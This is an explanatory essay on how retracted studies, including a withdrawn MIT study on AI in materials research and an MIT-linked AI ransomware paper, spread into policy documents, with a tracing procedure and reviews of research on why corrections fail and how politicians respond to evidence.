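Official documents cite withdrawn research fairly regularly. In *The spread of retracted research into policy literature*, Malkov, Yaqub and Siepel (2023) combined three databases to find policy documents that cited retracted papers, and interviewed some of the documents' authors. They found such citations for 2.3% of retracted papers, a rate similar to some estimates for ordinary research. Such a citation isn't always a mistake, because the policy document may be older than the retraction or may cite the paper to criticise it. A citation count also misses any speech that gives a number without a source, so it would include Lagarde's footnote but probably not Zaharieva's sentence.

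Researchers who cite a retracted paper rarely mention the retraction. Hsiao and Schneider (2021), in "Continued use of retracted papers", examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after its retraction, and only 5.4% acknowledged the retraction. Schneider and other colleagues had earlier studied citations of a fraudulent trial of omega-3 supplements for lung disease, which the journal retracted in 2008. Of the 112 later citations they could read in context, 107 didn't mention the retraction. Scientists have better access to journals than most officials do and more reason to check, so policy staff might do worse. A parliamentary research service with a formal updating process might do better, as the briefing for Congress suggests.

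One reason may be that people cite papers they haven't read. In "Read before you cite!", Simkin and Roychowdhury (2003) studied misprints in reference lists. When dozens of authors give the same wrong page number, most of them probably copied the reference from someone else. From these repeated errors, Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated that only about 20% of people who cite a paper have read it. The true share is probably higher, since someone can read a paper and still copy the reference to save typing.

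Woo and Walsh (2024), in *On the shoulders of fallen giants*, used citations that appeared after a retraction to test competing theories of why people cite particular work and how they find it. An author who looks up a retracted paper on the publisher's site will normally see a retraction notice, but one who copies the reference from an earlier article may not. A late citation therefore fits copying better than stubbornness, though it can't prove either in a particular case. A speechwriter working from last year's briefing may likewise repeat a withdrawn claim without having seen the correction.

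Timing makes this worse. Northwestern University's *Flawed research not retracted fast enough to prevent spread of misinformation* (2022) describes an analysis of papers that journals later retracted. News outlets and social media users often circulated these papers widely, and attention had typically faded before the retraction. MIT was fairly quick by comparison. Its announcement came about six months after the preprint and the press covered it extensively, but the number still appeared in the September speech.

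Wikipedia's editors corrected many citations to retracted papers quickly, but the median correction took 3.68 years, according to Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*. An AI system's abilities can change greatly in that time.

The more serious question is whether the withdrawn study changes anyone's conclusions. Medicine has the best data on this, because reviewers there pool the results of many trials, and other researchers can remove a retracted trial and recalculate. "Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem" (Xu et al., *BMJ*, 2025) identified 1,330 retracted trials and 847 systematic reviews that had used them, and recalculated 3,902 pooled results. Removing the retracted trials changed the direction of the effect in 8.4% of these results and its statistical significance in 16%, but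 most results kept both.

But the errors in the remainder spread to clinical guidelines. The same researchers found 68 reviews whose conclusions the retracted trials had distorted, and 157 guidelines had drawn on those reviews. A doctor who followed one of these guidelines might be relying on a fraudulent trial that the guideline never mentions. AI policy has few pooled analyses of this kind, and a briefing that summarises three studies is left with much less evidence when one of them is withdrawn. This is the main reason for anyone tracing a withdrawn claim to look beyond the documents that cite the study directly.

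### The ransomware paper

A second withdrawn paper with MIT's name on it, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), claimed that AI drove about 80% of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. Two of its authors worked at MIT Sloan, the university's business school, and two at the security company Safe Security.

The working paper dates from April 2025, and the trade press was still repeating its figure uncritically in September. Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had powered 80.83% of 2,800 incidents from 2023 and 2024, and called the data "comprehensive". Giving the figure to two decimal places probably helped it look like a measurement.

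Security researchers then criticized the paper. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes Kevin Beaumont, who responds to ransomware attacks professionally and said that incident data still pointed to familiar causes such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. Beaumont also objected that the paper cited reports by the US government's cybersecurity agency as evidence that attackers used generative AI, when those reports never mentioned AI. A reader could easily have thought that an official body supported the finding. Safe Security also had an interest in the finding, since Socket's *Security community slams MIT-linked report claiming AI powers 80% of ransomware* points out that the company sells an AI-driven product for assessing cyber risk.

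MIT Sloan took the paper off its website and, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*, said a revised version was on the way. Widespread criticism from experts forced the school to remove the paper, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*.

It is not known whether any government, regulator or parliament repeated the 80% figure. Cybersecurity agencies and legislators are an obvious audience for it, so their documents are worth searching, but the trade press coverage is not evidence that they used it. Beaumont's broader remark that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing" described attackers in 2025, so anyone using it in place of the figure should first check current incident reports.

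### A tracing procedure

Schneider, Woods and colleagues (2021), in *Recommendations from the Reducing the Inadvertent Spread of Retracted Science*, called for consistent and timely public information about retractions, so that people would come across it in their normal work. Until that exists for policy documents, someone has to trace each claim by hand. The steps below come from the cases above, and nobody has tested them as an intervention.

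1. **Find the first source.** Search for the number, its near neighbours ("39%", "almost 40%") and the key words around it. Read the original wording and note who or what the authors measured. If the speaker gave no source, ask the speaker's office, and mark the link as inferred until someone confirms it.
2. **List the documents that cite it.** Search by title and author as well as by number, because a search for "44%" would miss Lagarde's speech. Overton, a database of policy documents, covers many governments and think tanks. Transcripts of speeches and hearings usually need a separate search.
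3. **List the documents that cite those.** Include republished copies, translations and archives. This can go on for ever, so start with documents that feed into a decision somebody has yet to make, and stop when a new round turns up only material that nobody uses.
4. **Contact the owner of each document.** The right person is whoever can change the text, which is seldom the press office. Send the exact sentence, the retraction and a proposed replacement, and ask whether the conclusion still stands without the claim. A request about one sentence is easier to grant than a general complaint about AI hype.
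5. **Record the amendments.** Save a copy before and after, with dates. Check the overview and the recommendations as well as the paragraph that contained the claim, because a conclusion can stay behind after its evidence has gone. Keep "unchanged" separate from "not yet checked", and look again after a few months.

For the materials study, the record would look like this in December 2026:

| Document | What it took from the study | Link to the study | Amendment |
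|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing for Congress, 27 March 2025 | 44% more materials, a similar rise in patents, largest gains for the strongest scientists | Named in the text | Amended by 20 May 2025. The old version survives in an archive |
| Lagarde's speech, ECB website, 1 April 2025 | High performers gain most | Footnote | None as of July 2026 |
| Lagarde's speech, Bank for International Settlements website, 7 April 2025 | The same | Copy of the ECB speech | Not yet checked |
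| Zaharieva's speech, 25 September 2025 | Patent filings up by "almost 40%" | Inferred, not denied | None as of October 2025, not checked since |

Anyone seeking corrections should contact the Commission first, because its speech contains the false number itself and only its staff can say where the number came from. The ECB only needs to add a note beside one footnote.

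## Finding out why the claim is still believed

Some policymakers keep using the claim after seeing the correction. It's worth finding out why before sending them the correction again, because a clearer account of a study's flaws won't persuade someone who distrusts the university that withdrew it. Psychologists have proposed at least six explanations, and several can apply to the same person. The experiments supporting these explanations tested members of the public, mostly on invented stories.

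An invented case helps tell the explanations apart. An aide to a science minister read the MIT materials study in early 2025 and based part of a research-funding plan on it. In May, she heard that MIT had disowned the study. A year later, her plan still assumes that AI brings large gains in the laboratory.

### The correction left a gap

People who read about an event form a picture of what caused what, which psychologists call a situation model. A retraction removes a cause from that picture, often without replacing it. According to this explanation, people prefer a complete but wrong account to a correct one with a gap.

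Hey and colleagues tested this in their waterworks experiment by interrupting the story twice, once after the accusation against the company and once after its retraction. Each time they asked participants what they thought had happened and what might follow, and scored how far the answers relied on the accusation. Participants whose answers still relied more on the accusation after the retraction tended to agree with it more 45 minutes later (a correlation of 0.57). Part of that correlation is unsurprising, because the questions asked at those two points overlap somewhat.

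The study also found that, among participants who knew from the start how credible each speaker was, their understanding of the story before the retraction predicted their final answers about as well as their revised understanding did. The researchers infer that people had made a second version of the story and kept the first.

Some people also seem to use a discredited claim knowingly. The preprint *To be continued* describes six experiments with 1,446 people, in which participants often relied on information they recognised as misleading. They said it was relevant and explained things, which is hard to attribute to forgetting.

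A gap doesn't guarantee continued influence, though. In their experiments about John, Mickelberg and colleagues gave people details that the damaging claim would help to explain, such as a visit to a marriage therapist with his wife, but most of the experiments found no continued influence.

If this is the aide's problem, she will accept that the study is worthless and then ask what else explains the facts, for example, "If AI doesn't speed up discovery, why is every materials company buying it?" That is a fair question, and she won't find the answer in MIT's announcement.

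### The correction doesn't come to mind

Another possibility is that the aide has stored both the claim and the correction but recalls only the claim while drafting. *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change* describes an asymmetry that could cause this. People who remember the correction also remember the claim, because the correction is about the claim, but they can remember the claim without the correction.

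Hey and colleagues cite some support for this from earlier work, in which continued influence was stronger when people remembered the retraction less well. But forgetting can't fully explain the effect. *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates* (Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports two online experiments with more than 900 Americans. Participants read mock social media posts that accused fictional candidates of misconduct, some followed by a factual refutation. Candidates who had been accused and then cleared still got lower ratings than candidates who were never accused, both immediately and two days later.

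The researchers then looked only at candidates for whom a participant correctly identified which posts they had seen. The effect persisted after two days, at about a third of a standard deviation. Many participants had no such candidates, so this analysis covers people with unusually good memories. Recognising a post is also easier than recalling it unprompted. The result shows that people can remember a refutation and still mark a candidate down, but not that the refutation came to mind when they gave their ratings.

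This explanation is probably the easiest to check. The aide corrects herself as soon as anyone mentions the study ("oh yes, MIT withdrew that"), but she uses the figure again in her next draft.

### The claim has become familiar

Repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people can take that ease as a sign that it is true. The review *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* points out that corrections may add to this effect, because they usually have to repeat the claim.

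Repeating a claim to correct it seems fairly safe. In the eye-movement study *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, readers relied less on the retracted cause of a news event, and recalled the retraction better, when the correction explicitly reminded them of that cause.

Repetition without a correction is the more likely cause. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* lists the number of times people saw the false information as one of the factors that change the size of the continued influence effect. Staff in a policy office may see the same figure in a consultant's slides, a speech and a briefing, with no sign that all three took it from one paper.

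An aide in this position is confident in the figure but can't say where it came from or what it measures. When told that the study has been withdrawn, she says she has seen the number in several places.

### The person drew wider conclusions

The aide may no longer believe the claim but still believe what she concluded from it. *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail* (van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that tested this. In the first, 263 American adults read a news article about a fictional fraud, and half of them then read a correction. The correction reduced belief in the fraud more than it reduced what people had inferred about the accused person's character and likely behaviour. The second experiment, with 429 Dutch adults, found the same pattern with several formats of correction.

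The researchers' explanation is mostly about inference. Someone who reads that a man committed fraud may conclude that he is dishonest. A correction says only that he didn't commit this fraud, so readers have to work out for themselves that they have lost their reason for doubting his honesty, and many apparently don't.

*The Narrow Reach of Targeted Corrections*, by Carey, Chun and colleagues, reports a similar result for a real claim. After Arizona's 2022 election for governor, 2,896 Americans read either an article about birdwatching or a fact-check of the false claim that only voting sites in conservative areas of one county had trouble counting ballots. The fact-check lowered belief in that claim by 0.27 points on a four-point scale, but the reduction was 0.11 points when the researchers asked again about a month later. It had no measurable effect on confidence in national elections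 or on beliefs about how common fraud was.

The two studies show slightly different things. Carey and colleagues chose not to show participants the false claim first, so many of the participants' general beliefs about fraud must have come from elsewhere. Problems with the count in one county are also weak evidence about fraud across the country, so a sensible reader might well learn little about the country from the fact-check.

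Corrections do sometimes change general beliefs. Carey and colleagues cite one experiment in which correcting people's mistakes about the content of refugee policy shifted their attitudes to immigration, and another in which fact-checks of Donald Trump's claims about the 2020 election raised confidence in that election. Perhaps a correction is more likely to change a general belief that rests directly on the corrected fact, but these studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

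The feelings a claim produces may also outlast belief in it. Van Huijstee's doctoral thesis, *As a Matter of Fact, Facts Don’t Always Matter* (2026), reports that corrections changed people's belief in a claim more than they changed the negative attitudes it had produced. In VU Amsterdam's *Misinformation leaves lasting impression even after correction* (2026), she says corrections work best when they also explain exactly why the claim is wrong.

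The aide's wider conclusions might be that AI helps the best scientists most, or that laboratories without it will fall behind. She may volunteer that the study was worthless but still see no reason to change her recommendation. The amended briefing for Congress similarly kept an unsupported conclusion.

### The person distrusts the corrector

Hey and colleagues attributed the accusation and the retraction to different people, each either a journalist with a record of accurate reporting or a blogger who had misled readers before. When participants knew the source's record before reading each statement, a credible accuser increased the accusation's continued influence and a credible retractor reduced it by about the same amount.

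When participants learned who the speakers were only after reading the statements and answering questions about them, the information made no difference to their answers 45 minutes later. If continued influence depended only on what people recall when they answer, this late information should have had some effect. People apparently need to know how far to trust a speaker while they are taking the information in.

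Participants who knew only the accuser's name relied on the accusation about as much as those who knew he was a credible journalist. An aide who first hears a figure introduced with "a study found" might likewise trust it fully, and might still do so after learning a month later that it came from a vendor.

Distrust can also result from one of the other problems. *Vaccination against misinformation* suggests that people feel uncomfortable when a retraction would leave a gap, and avoid the discomfort by believing the retraction less. In that study, people who hadn't been warned about misinformation believed the original claim more than the retraction, even when the retractor was an expert or trustworthy. *Can you believe it?* (Ecker and Antonio, 2021) had found a similar pattern.

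It helps to ask the aide whose word she would accept. If she names somebody, such as a materials scientist she has worked with, distrust of MIT is a plausible explanation and that person is the obvious one to ring. If she wouldn't accept anyone's word, her complaint about MIT probably isn't her real reason for rejecting the correction.

### The person has a stake in the conclusion

A claim can be hard to give up if the minister has repeated it in public or a programme depends on it. People tend to examine evidence more critically when it is unwelcome.

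Evidence from the public is mixed on whether people keep believing a corrected claim because it suits their politics, which is many people's first guess about politicians. In *The Role of Worldview Congruence in Misinformation Correction* (2025), Sanna, Pilditch and Lagnado had 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans read about a politician whom one prosecutor accused of taking a bribe and another cleared. Belief in the bribe rose by about eight points on a 100-point scale after the accusation. It returned to its starting level after the correction, whichever party the politician belonged to. Cohen and colleagues also found that participants' political orientation made no difference to how much misinformation kept influencing them after it was corrected, although few of the posts in their study contained party cues.

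We can't infer much about ministers from either result. Eight points is a small effect to undo, and the participants in an online experiment had not taken a public position on the fictional politician. Sanna and colleagues also cite studies with contrary findings, including one in which supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq were more likely to keep believing retracted reports that favoured it.

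One sign that someone has a stake in a claim is that they keep giving new grounds for the same conclusion, as when the Commission's spokesperson offered a different source for Zaharieva's patent figure. A double standard is better evidence. One could test for this by asking the aide to imagine that MIT had withdrawn, in the same words, a study that found AI useless in laboratories. If she would have accepted that withdrawal at once, her objections to the real one aren't really about its quality.

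### When it is reasonable to go on believing

All six explanations apply only if the aide is making a mistake, and she may not be. A withdrawn study is rarely the only reason to believe a claim, and a simple calculation shows how confident she should still be.

Suppose that before reading the study she gave a probability of 0.30 to the statement that AI greatly speeds up research. That is odds of 3 to 7. Suppose also that a result like the study's is four times likelier if the statement is true than if it is false. Multiplying the first number by four gives odds of 12 to 7, a probability of 12/19, or 0.63. The rest follows in the same way:

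| What the aide has to go on | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Her view before the study | 3 to 7 | 0.30 |
| The study, taken at face value | 12 to 7 | 0.63 |
| The study, fully withdrawn | 3 to 7 | 0.30 |
| The study withdrawn, and new independent evidence that is twice as likely if the statement is true | 6 to 7 | 0.46 |

Full withdrawal takes her back to 0.30 rather than to zero, because MIT said that the data were unreliable, not that AI fails to speed up research. If good independent evidence has arrived since, the correct answer is 0.46, not 0.30. In that case, only belief above 0.46 is continued influence, so if she still says 0.63, the excess is 0.17.

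It matters a lot that the new evidence is independent. Suppose it consists of two reports that copied their figure from the withdrawn study, and the aide counts each as twice as likely if the statement is true as if it is false. Her odds go from 3 to 7 back up to 12 to 7, where the study had put them. She would feel that she had checked other sources and updated properly, but the withdrawal would have had no effect on her odds.

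She may also doubt the withdrawal. MIT gave no reasons, so she might think there is one chance in five that the study was sound. Her belief should then be a weighted average of 0.63 and 0.30, which is about 0.37. This doubt justifies staying a little above her starting point of 0.30, but not staying near 0.63.

Madsen, Desai and Pilditch (2019), in *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation*, make a more general version of this objection. They gave 101 people short news stories in which a source made a claim and then the same source or another one denied it. Participants also estimated how likely each source was to be wrong in various circumstances. The researchers put these estimates into a Bayesian network, a model for calculating what someone ought to believe given their other beliefs.

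According to the model, belief in the claim should stay above its starting level after the denial, and trust in the sources should fall. This is because the second speaker already knows what the first one said, so readers can't treat the denial as an entirely independent observation that cancels out the claim.

The same participants could look misinformed or overcorrected depending on the question. They showed the usual continued influence when they rated their agreement with statements about the story, but when the researchers asked directly how likely the claim was, their answers fell below the starting level, and so lower than the model allowed. (The researchers estimated that level from a control group's answers, so it is only approximate.) A later paper, *The rational continued influence of misinformation* (2020), adds that many participants held assumptions that would justify continued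 influence, but very few could carry out the updating that the model requires, so even a defensible belief may not result from careful reasoning.

The objection seems right when a correction is just one party contradicting another, such as a rival's rebuttal or a company's denial. It is much weaker when an institution withdraws the data, because little of the original evidence is then left to weigh against the correction.

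In practice nobody can get numbers this precise from a minister, because the likelihood ratios are judgements and people are bad at remembering what they used to think. But the arithmetic does show that it is useful to ask what the minister would believe if the study had never appeared, and what they have learned since from other sources.

### When the claim was too low

The calculation also works in the other direction. Suppose an official starts at 0.30 on the same statement and then reads a study whose result is four times as likely if AI does not greatly speed up research. The odds fall to 3 to 28, a probability of about 0.10. If the study turns out to be wrong or outdated, the official should return to 0.30, or rise to 0.46 given the same new evidence as before. An official who stays at 0.10 is under continued influence as much as the aide who stays at 0.63, but the official's error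 is much easier to mistake for healthy scepticism.

The claim that AI progress had stalled when GPT-5 came out is a useful test because evidence available at the time already contradicted it. The replies below are from an imaginary official who has seen METR's measurements but still plans as if progress has stopped.

| Explanation | What the official might say |
|---|---|
| Gap | "Then why was everyone so disappointed with GPT-5?" |
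| Correction not recalled | "Yes, I did see the METR figures. I wasn't thinking of them when I wrote this." |
| Familiarity | "It's common knowledge that AI hit a wall." |
| Wider conclusions | "Fine, it's still improving, but we can leave regulation until the 2030s." |
| Distrust | "The AI companies would say that, wouldn't they?" |
| Stake | "We've just published a strategy that assumes slow progress." |

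A good answer to the first reply is that users had already seen much of the improvement in o1 and o3. Just quoting METR's figures to the official doesn't answer that question.

Distrust is harder to deal with when the mistaken claim understates what AI can do than when it overstates it. Much of the evidence that AI can do more comes from companies that profit when people believe it, so some skepticism is reasonable. The official should still be able to say what evidence from outside the companies would be enough. METR's measurements might be, as might a proof that anyone can check by computer.

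Correcting an overstated claim about AI could lead people to underestimate it. Van Huijstee's thesis reports that negative misinformation about COVID-19 went on persuading people after a correction, whereas correcting positive misinformation left people with a more negative view than they had held before hearing it. If the same holds for AI, an official who learns that an impressive result was false might end up more dismissive of AI than before hearing of the result. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it is a reason to ask the aide what she now thinks AI can do, as well as whether she has dropped the claim.

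### Questions to put to a policymaker or an aide

These questions follow from the explanations above, but nobody has validated them as a diagnostic tool. They are worded for the example of the aide and the materials study. The order matters because the third question reminds her of the correction, which would distort her answers to the first two if it came before them.

1. **"How much do you expect AI to speed up research, and why?"** Note whether she brings up the withdrawn claim without prompting. Mentioning it isn't proof that she believes it.
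2. **"Where does that come from?"** A confident answer with no source suggests familiarity.
3. **"Has anything happened to that study since?"** If she has never heard of the withdrawal, none of the six explanations applies and she simply needs to be told. If she remembers it and changes her answer, the correction wasn't coming to mind.
4. **"What have you seen since that doesn't rely on it?"** Good independent evidence may mean that she is right. Check whether her other sources copied the same figure.
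5. **"If the study is worthless, what is left unexplained?"** A ready answer points to a gap.
6. **"What else did you conclude from it?"** Go through the conclusions one at a time and ask what now supports each of them.
7. **"Whose word would you take that it was wrong?"** A name suggests distrust of this particular corrector.
8. **"What would you have to change if you dropped it?"** A long pause, or a long list, suggests a stake. An aide may answer this one more frankly than her minister would, and more frankly in private than in a meeting.

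## How elected politicians respond to evidence against their beliefs

In some experiments, elected politicians misread evidence they disliked, while in others they changed their minds because of it. Much of this difference probably comes from what the researchers asked politicians to do with the evidence. In still other experiments, most politicians never looked at the evidence.

In these experiments, researchers either gave politicians new evidence or pressured them not to say false things, nearly always on subjects other than AI. Unlike the warehouse-fire experiment, none of them presented a claim and then corrected it. The results are still a better guide to how a minister might treat an unwelcome correction than any results from students or the general public.

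### Danish councillors and the better supplier

In November 2014, researchers emailed surveys to all 2,445 city councillors in Denmark. Danish councils are responsible for schools and elder care, and the parties have argued for decades over whether private companies should provide such services. That dispute is well suited to studying motivated reasoning, or reasoning towards a conclusion one already wants.

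In one experiment, 889 councillors saw a table counting the satisfied and dissatisfied users of two elder care suppliers. The raw counts didn't show which supplier did better, so councillors had to work out percentages. One supplier had satisfied 83.0% of its users and the other 74.7%. Some councillors saw the names "supplier A" and "supplier B". Others saw one labelled municipal and the other private, and the researchers decided at random which had the better figures.

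Councillors' views on privatisation made no difference to whether they got the answer right when the suppliers had neutral names, but made a large difference when the real labels were used. The researchers estimated that councillors whose views best fitted the figures would pick the better supplier 92% of the time, while those whose views clashed most with the figures would do so only 57% of the time, not much better than guessing. These estimates are for councillors at the ends of the scale, so the gap between moderates would be smaller.

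The researchers told another group in advance that they would have to write an argument for their answer, suitable for discussion with someone who disagreed. Having to justify a judgement often makes ordinary people more careful. The politicians became more biased under this requirement, while a sample of the Danish public became less biased, although the public's change was only borderline statistically significant.

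| Who answered | Figures clash with their views | Figures fit their views | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillors | 57% | 92% | 35 points |
| Councillors who had to justify the answer | 44% | 98% | 54 points |
| Public | 32% | 83% | 51 points |
| Public who had to justify the answer | 47% | 81% | 34 points |

Laziness doesn't seem to be the reason. In a separate experiment in 2016, 718 councillors clicked through figures about two schools. Those who had to justify their answer spent 29.3 seconds reading, compared with 24.3 for the others. If the elder-care result is a guide, they spent some of that extra effort defending what they already thought.

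Experience may matter too. Having to justify themselves had no effect on councillors first elected a year earlier, so the whole effect came from those with at least five years in office. When the satisfaction figures were unwelcome, these experienced councillors more often based their arguments on something else, such as fairness or staff training. The experiment was not designed to compare new and experienced councillors, so it is only a plausible explanation that politicians learn to do this in office.

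In another experiment, with 954 councillors, researchers tested whether more evidence would have helped. They invited the same 2,445 people in the same month, so many politicians probably took part in both experiments and the results aren't fully independent. This time the tables showed how often public and private centres succeeded in rehabilitating injured patients. Councillors saw figures for one, three or five kinds of treatment, and for each kind the better provider succeeded about 83% of the time, compared with 75% for the other.

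When the private provider was better, the gap in estimated success rates between councillors with welcome and unwelcome figures grew from 28 percentage points with one set of figures to 50 with five. Most of this growth came from councillors who liked the answer, whose rate rose from 77% to 92%. The rate for the others hardly changed, so the extra evidence neither backfired nor helped those who most needed it. When the public provider was better, the pattern looked similar but could have been due to chance.

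The councillors were asked which supplier did best according to the figures. Knowing things about private care that weren't in the table would be a good reason to distrust the figures, but it wouldn't justify a wrong answer to that question. A better defence is that a wrong answer had no consequences for them. Some may have ticked the supplier they preferred to state an opinion, and might have worked out the percentages properly before signing a contract.

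### Politicians who changed their minds

Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, got a much more encouraging result from a national survey of US state and local policymakers. He showed some of them established expert findings on three disputes: needle exchanges, the safety of genetically modified food, and rent control (Political Science Now, *Does expert opinion matter to politicians?*). Lee chose the disputes so that some findings would be awkward for Republicans and others for Democrats. He compared officials who saw the findings with officials who didn't, and compared the same officials before and after seeing them.

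In both comparisons, officials' beliefs and policy preferences moved towards the evidence, whether or not it suited their party. In *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024) re-ran the original study's published code and got the same results apart from minor discrepancies. This supports the analysis, but it can't show that a new sample of politicians would react the same way.

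The quality of the evidence also matters. In Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, Daniel Bergan and three colleagues describe an experiment with 232 elected local officials, including mayors, county commissioners and school board members. Each official read either strong or weak evidence on two of four policies. Strong evidence came from several studies with large samples, and weak evidence from one small study or an anecdote. For example, the strong evidence on cash payments to poorer residents drew on scholarly reviews of American programmes, and the weak evidence cited a local news story about one small scheme in Birmingham, Alabama.

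Strong evidence raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, and weak evidence barely changed it. Conservatives found even strong evidence about cash payments less convincing than other officials did. On rent control, they were more likely than others to find weak evidence convincing, but that difference disappeared when the evidence was strong. The researchers say the result applies best to local issues that get little national attention. Officials who answer an emailed survey from academics may also be unusually interested in research.

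Both American experiments included rent control. The strong evidence that Bergan and his colleagues presented increased support for it. Economists are mostly critical of rent control, so the expert finding that Lee presented probably pointed the other way. If so, researchers moved two groups of officials in opposite directions on the same policy by showing them different evidence. Responding to evidence is a good trait in a politician, but a politician who does so may still be unable to tell well-supported claims from poorly supported ones. A legislator who had learned to trust big studies over anecdotes would have had good reason to believe the withdrawn MIT study of AI in materials research.

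In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) studied officials in Brazil, where mayors have real power over local policy. They first asked 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, what effect they expected from a programme for young children. The officials could then bid for the results of a real study, using tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average, they bid tickets worth about $36.

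The politicians who saw the results moved their estimates part of the way towards them, and further when the study was large, though about a quarter didn't change their estimates. They didn't generally twist the results to fit their expectations, although the experiment was too small to rule out some bias of that kind.

A second experiment tested whether mayors would act on evidence. Hjort and colleagues randomly selected about half of 1,818 mayors due at a convention and invited them to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Of those invited, 37.9% attended. Between 15 and 24 months later, town hall officials reported whether they were sending such letters. Attending raised the chance that they were by 10 percentage points, from a base of 32%. Averaged over everyone invited, including those who didn't attend, the gain was roughly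 four points.

Unlike most of these experiments, this one measured whether evidence changed policy, and the result is strong. But it tested about the easiest case possible. The letters cost little, no party opposes them, no mayor had to admit being wrong, and the mayors heard about the letters from their own national association.

At least some politicians judge evidence partly by who sends it, even when the policy is uncontroversial. In *Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption*, García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues had think tanks and newspapers of opposite leanings, and a research institution with no obvious leaning, tell local policymakers about a cost-effective policy with no ideological content. Adoption was 65% higher when the sender shared the policymaker's ideology.

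### Most politicians never opened the data

Politicians have to see a correction before they can accept or resist it. Earlier surveys had shown that American legislators often misjudge what their own voters want, a mistake they have an obvious interest in fixing. In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2020) tried to correct it by inviting 2,346 legislators to use an online dashboard showing their constituents' opinions on policy.

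Two experiments offered legislators data on their constituents' views. Despite extensive efforts to reach them, only 11% of legislators opened the data in one experiment and 2.3% in the other. Those who opened it were no more accurate about their constituents' views than before.

Kalla and Porter suggest that elected officials may resist factual information. Few officials looked at the dashboard they were offered, but that doesn't show resistance by itself, because a legislator may delete an email from two academics simply because they have too many others to read. It is more worrying that officials' beliefs didn't become more accurate. But with so few of them looking, a modest improvement would have been hard to detect, and someone who glanced at the dashboard once may not have remembered it when surveyed later.

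By comparison, nearly four in ten of the Brazilian mayors attended, giving up time they could have spent meeting other politicians. They had already travelled to the convention, an organisation they belonged to was running the session, and the session concerned something they could do on returning home. It is impossible to say which of these conditions explains the turnout, but people who correct claims about AI usually have none of them. The scientists who wrote to von der Leyen did get a reply, but their letter had 73 signatures and a good deal of press coverage.

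### Public fact-checks change what politicians say

Instead of trying to persuade politicians, a critic can also create consequences for making false statements. Nyhan and Reifler (2014), in *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, tested this before the November 2012 election on 1,169 state legislators in nine American states that each had a local branch of the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact.

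The researchers sent one randomly chosen group three letters between August and October, warning that "politicians who lie put their reputations and careers at risk" and enclosing examples of PolitiFact's harshest rating, "pants on fire". They told a second group by letter only that they were studying the accuracy of politicians' statements, in case knowing about the study was enough to change the politicians' behaviour. They sent no letters to a third group.

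Legislators who got the warnings were substantially less likely to receive a bad rating or to have their accuracy questioned in public. They seem to have disliked the letters, since only 21% returned the enclosed postcard to acknowledge receipt, compared with 34% of those who got the neutral version.

Politicians may have reason to worry about how voters respond to fact-checks. *The Reputational Penalty* (2025) reports three studies of the American public in which fact-checks of abortion misinformation lowered people's opinion of the politicians who had spread it.

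Fewer complaints about accuracy could mean that the legislators checked their facts, or that they said less. Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026), in *Fact-Checking Politicians*, could distinguish between these explanations because they collected every public statement that the main Italian news agencies reported from 55 members of parliament over sixteen weeks in 2021. They worked with Pagella Politica, Italy's leading fact-checking organisation. Each week for ten weeks, they randomly selected one politician who had said something false the week before, and one of that politician's false statements. Pagella Politica published its verdict on the statement that Monday and tagged the politician on Twitter.

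The ten politicians who went through this made fewer false statements afterwards, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the effect lasted for up to eight weeks. Some of the drop would have happened anyway, because politicians picked just after a worse week than usual tend to make fewer false statements the next week. The researchers therefore also compared the ten only with politicians who had said something false in the same week but weren't drawn, and the drop was still about a fifth of a standard deviation.

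However, the politicians didn't make more correct statements. They made fewer statements, and a larger share of them were too vague to check. Politicians whom Pagella Politica had already caught making incorrect statements in the previous year reacted at least as strongly as the rest. Mattozzi and colleagues take this as a sign that politicians weren't simply learning from honest mistakes. That isn't conclusive, because a politician who has been corrected on one subject can still make an honest mistake on another.

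The European Commission's answer to the scientists' letter fits this pattern, because it was vaguer and harder to test than von der Leyen's forecast. One reply can't show that the letter caused the change in wording or that anyone at the Commission changed their mind.

Public pressure can probably stop politicians from repeating a false number in speeches. It is doubtful that it also corrects the belief behind the number, which neither the American nor the Italian researchers measured. A politician who has been embarrassed over an AI claim might also avoid the subject later, even when there is a sound warning to give.

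### What legislators do with information about AI

One large experiment on American legislators did concern AI. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some offices got a story about AI, some got expert information, and a comparison group got background on the think tank. The emails also varied in whether they presented AI as an issue of technological competition or of ethics. The researchers counted link clicks, webinar registrations and webinar attendance.

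Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the comparison group and stories raised it by 34%, a small enough difference that Schiff and Schiff call them equally effective. The competition and ethics versions did equally well. Offices in more professional legislatures, and in states with less experience of AI policy, responded more to both expert information and stories.

This suggests that a story can get a legislative office's attention as well as expert evidence can, even on a technical subject. It doesn't show that stories persuade legislators, because a click shows attention, not belief, and in many offices an aide probably did the clicking. The percentages are also relative to a comparison group, so most offices could have ignored the email despite a 34% increase. A false story may get as much attention as a true one. For example, a moving account of an AI tutor that rescued a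 failing school would spread whether or not the school's results improved.

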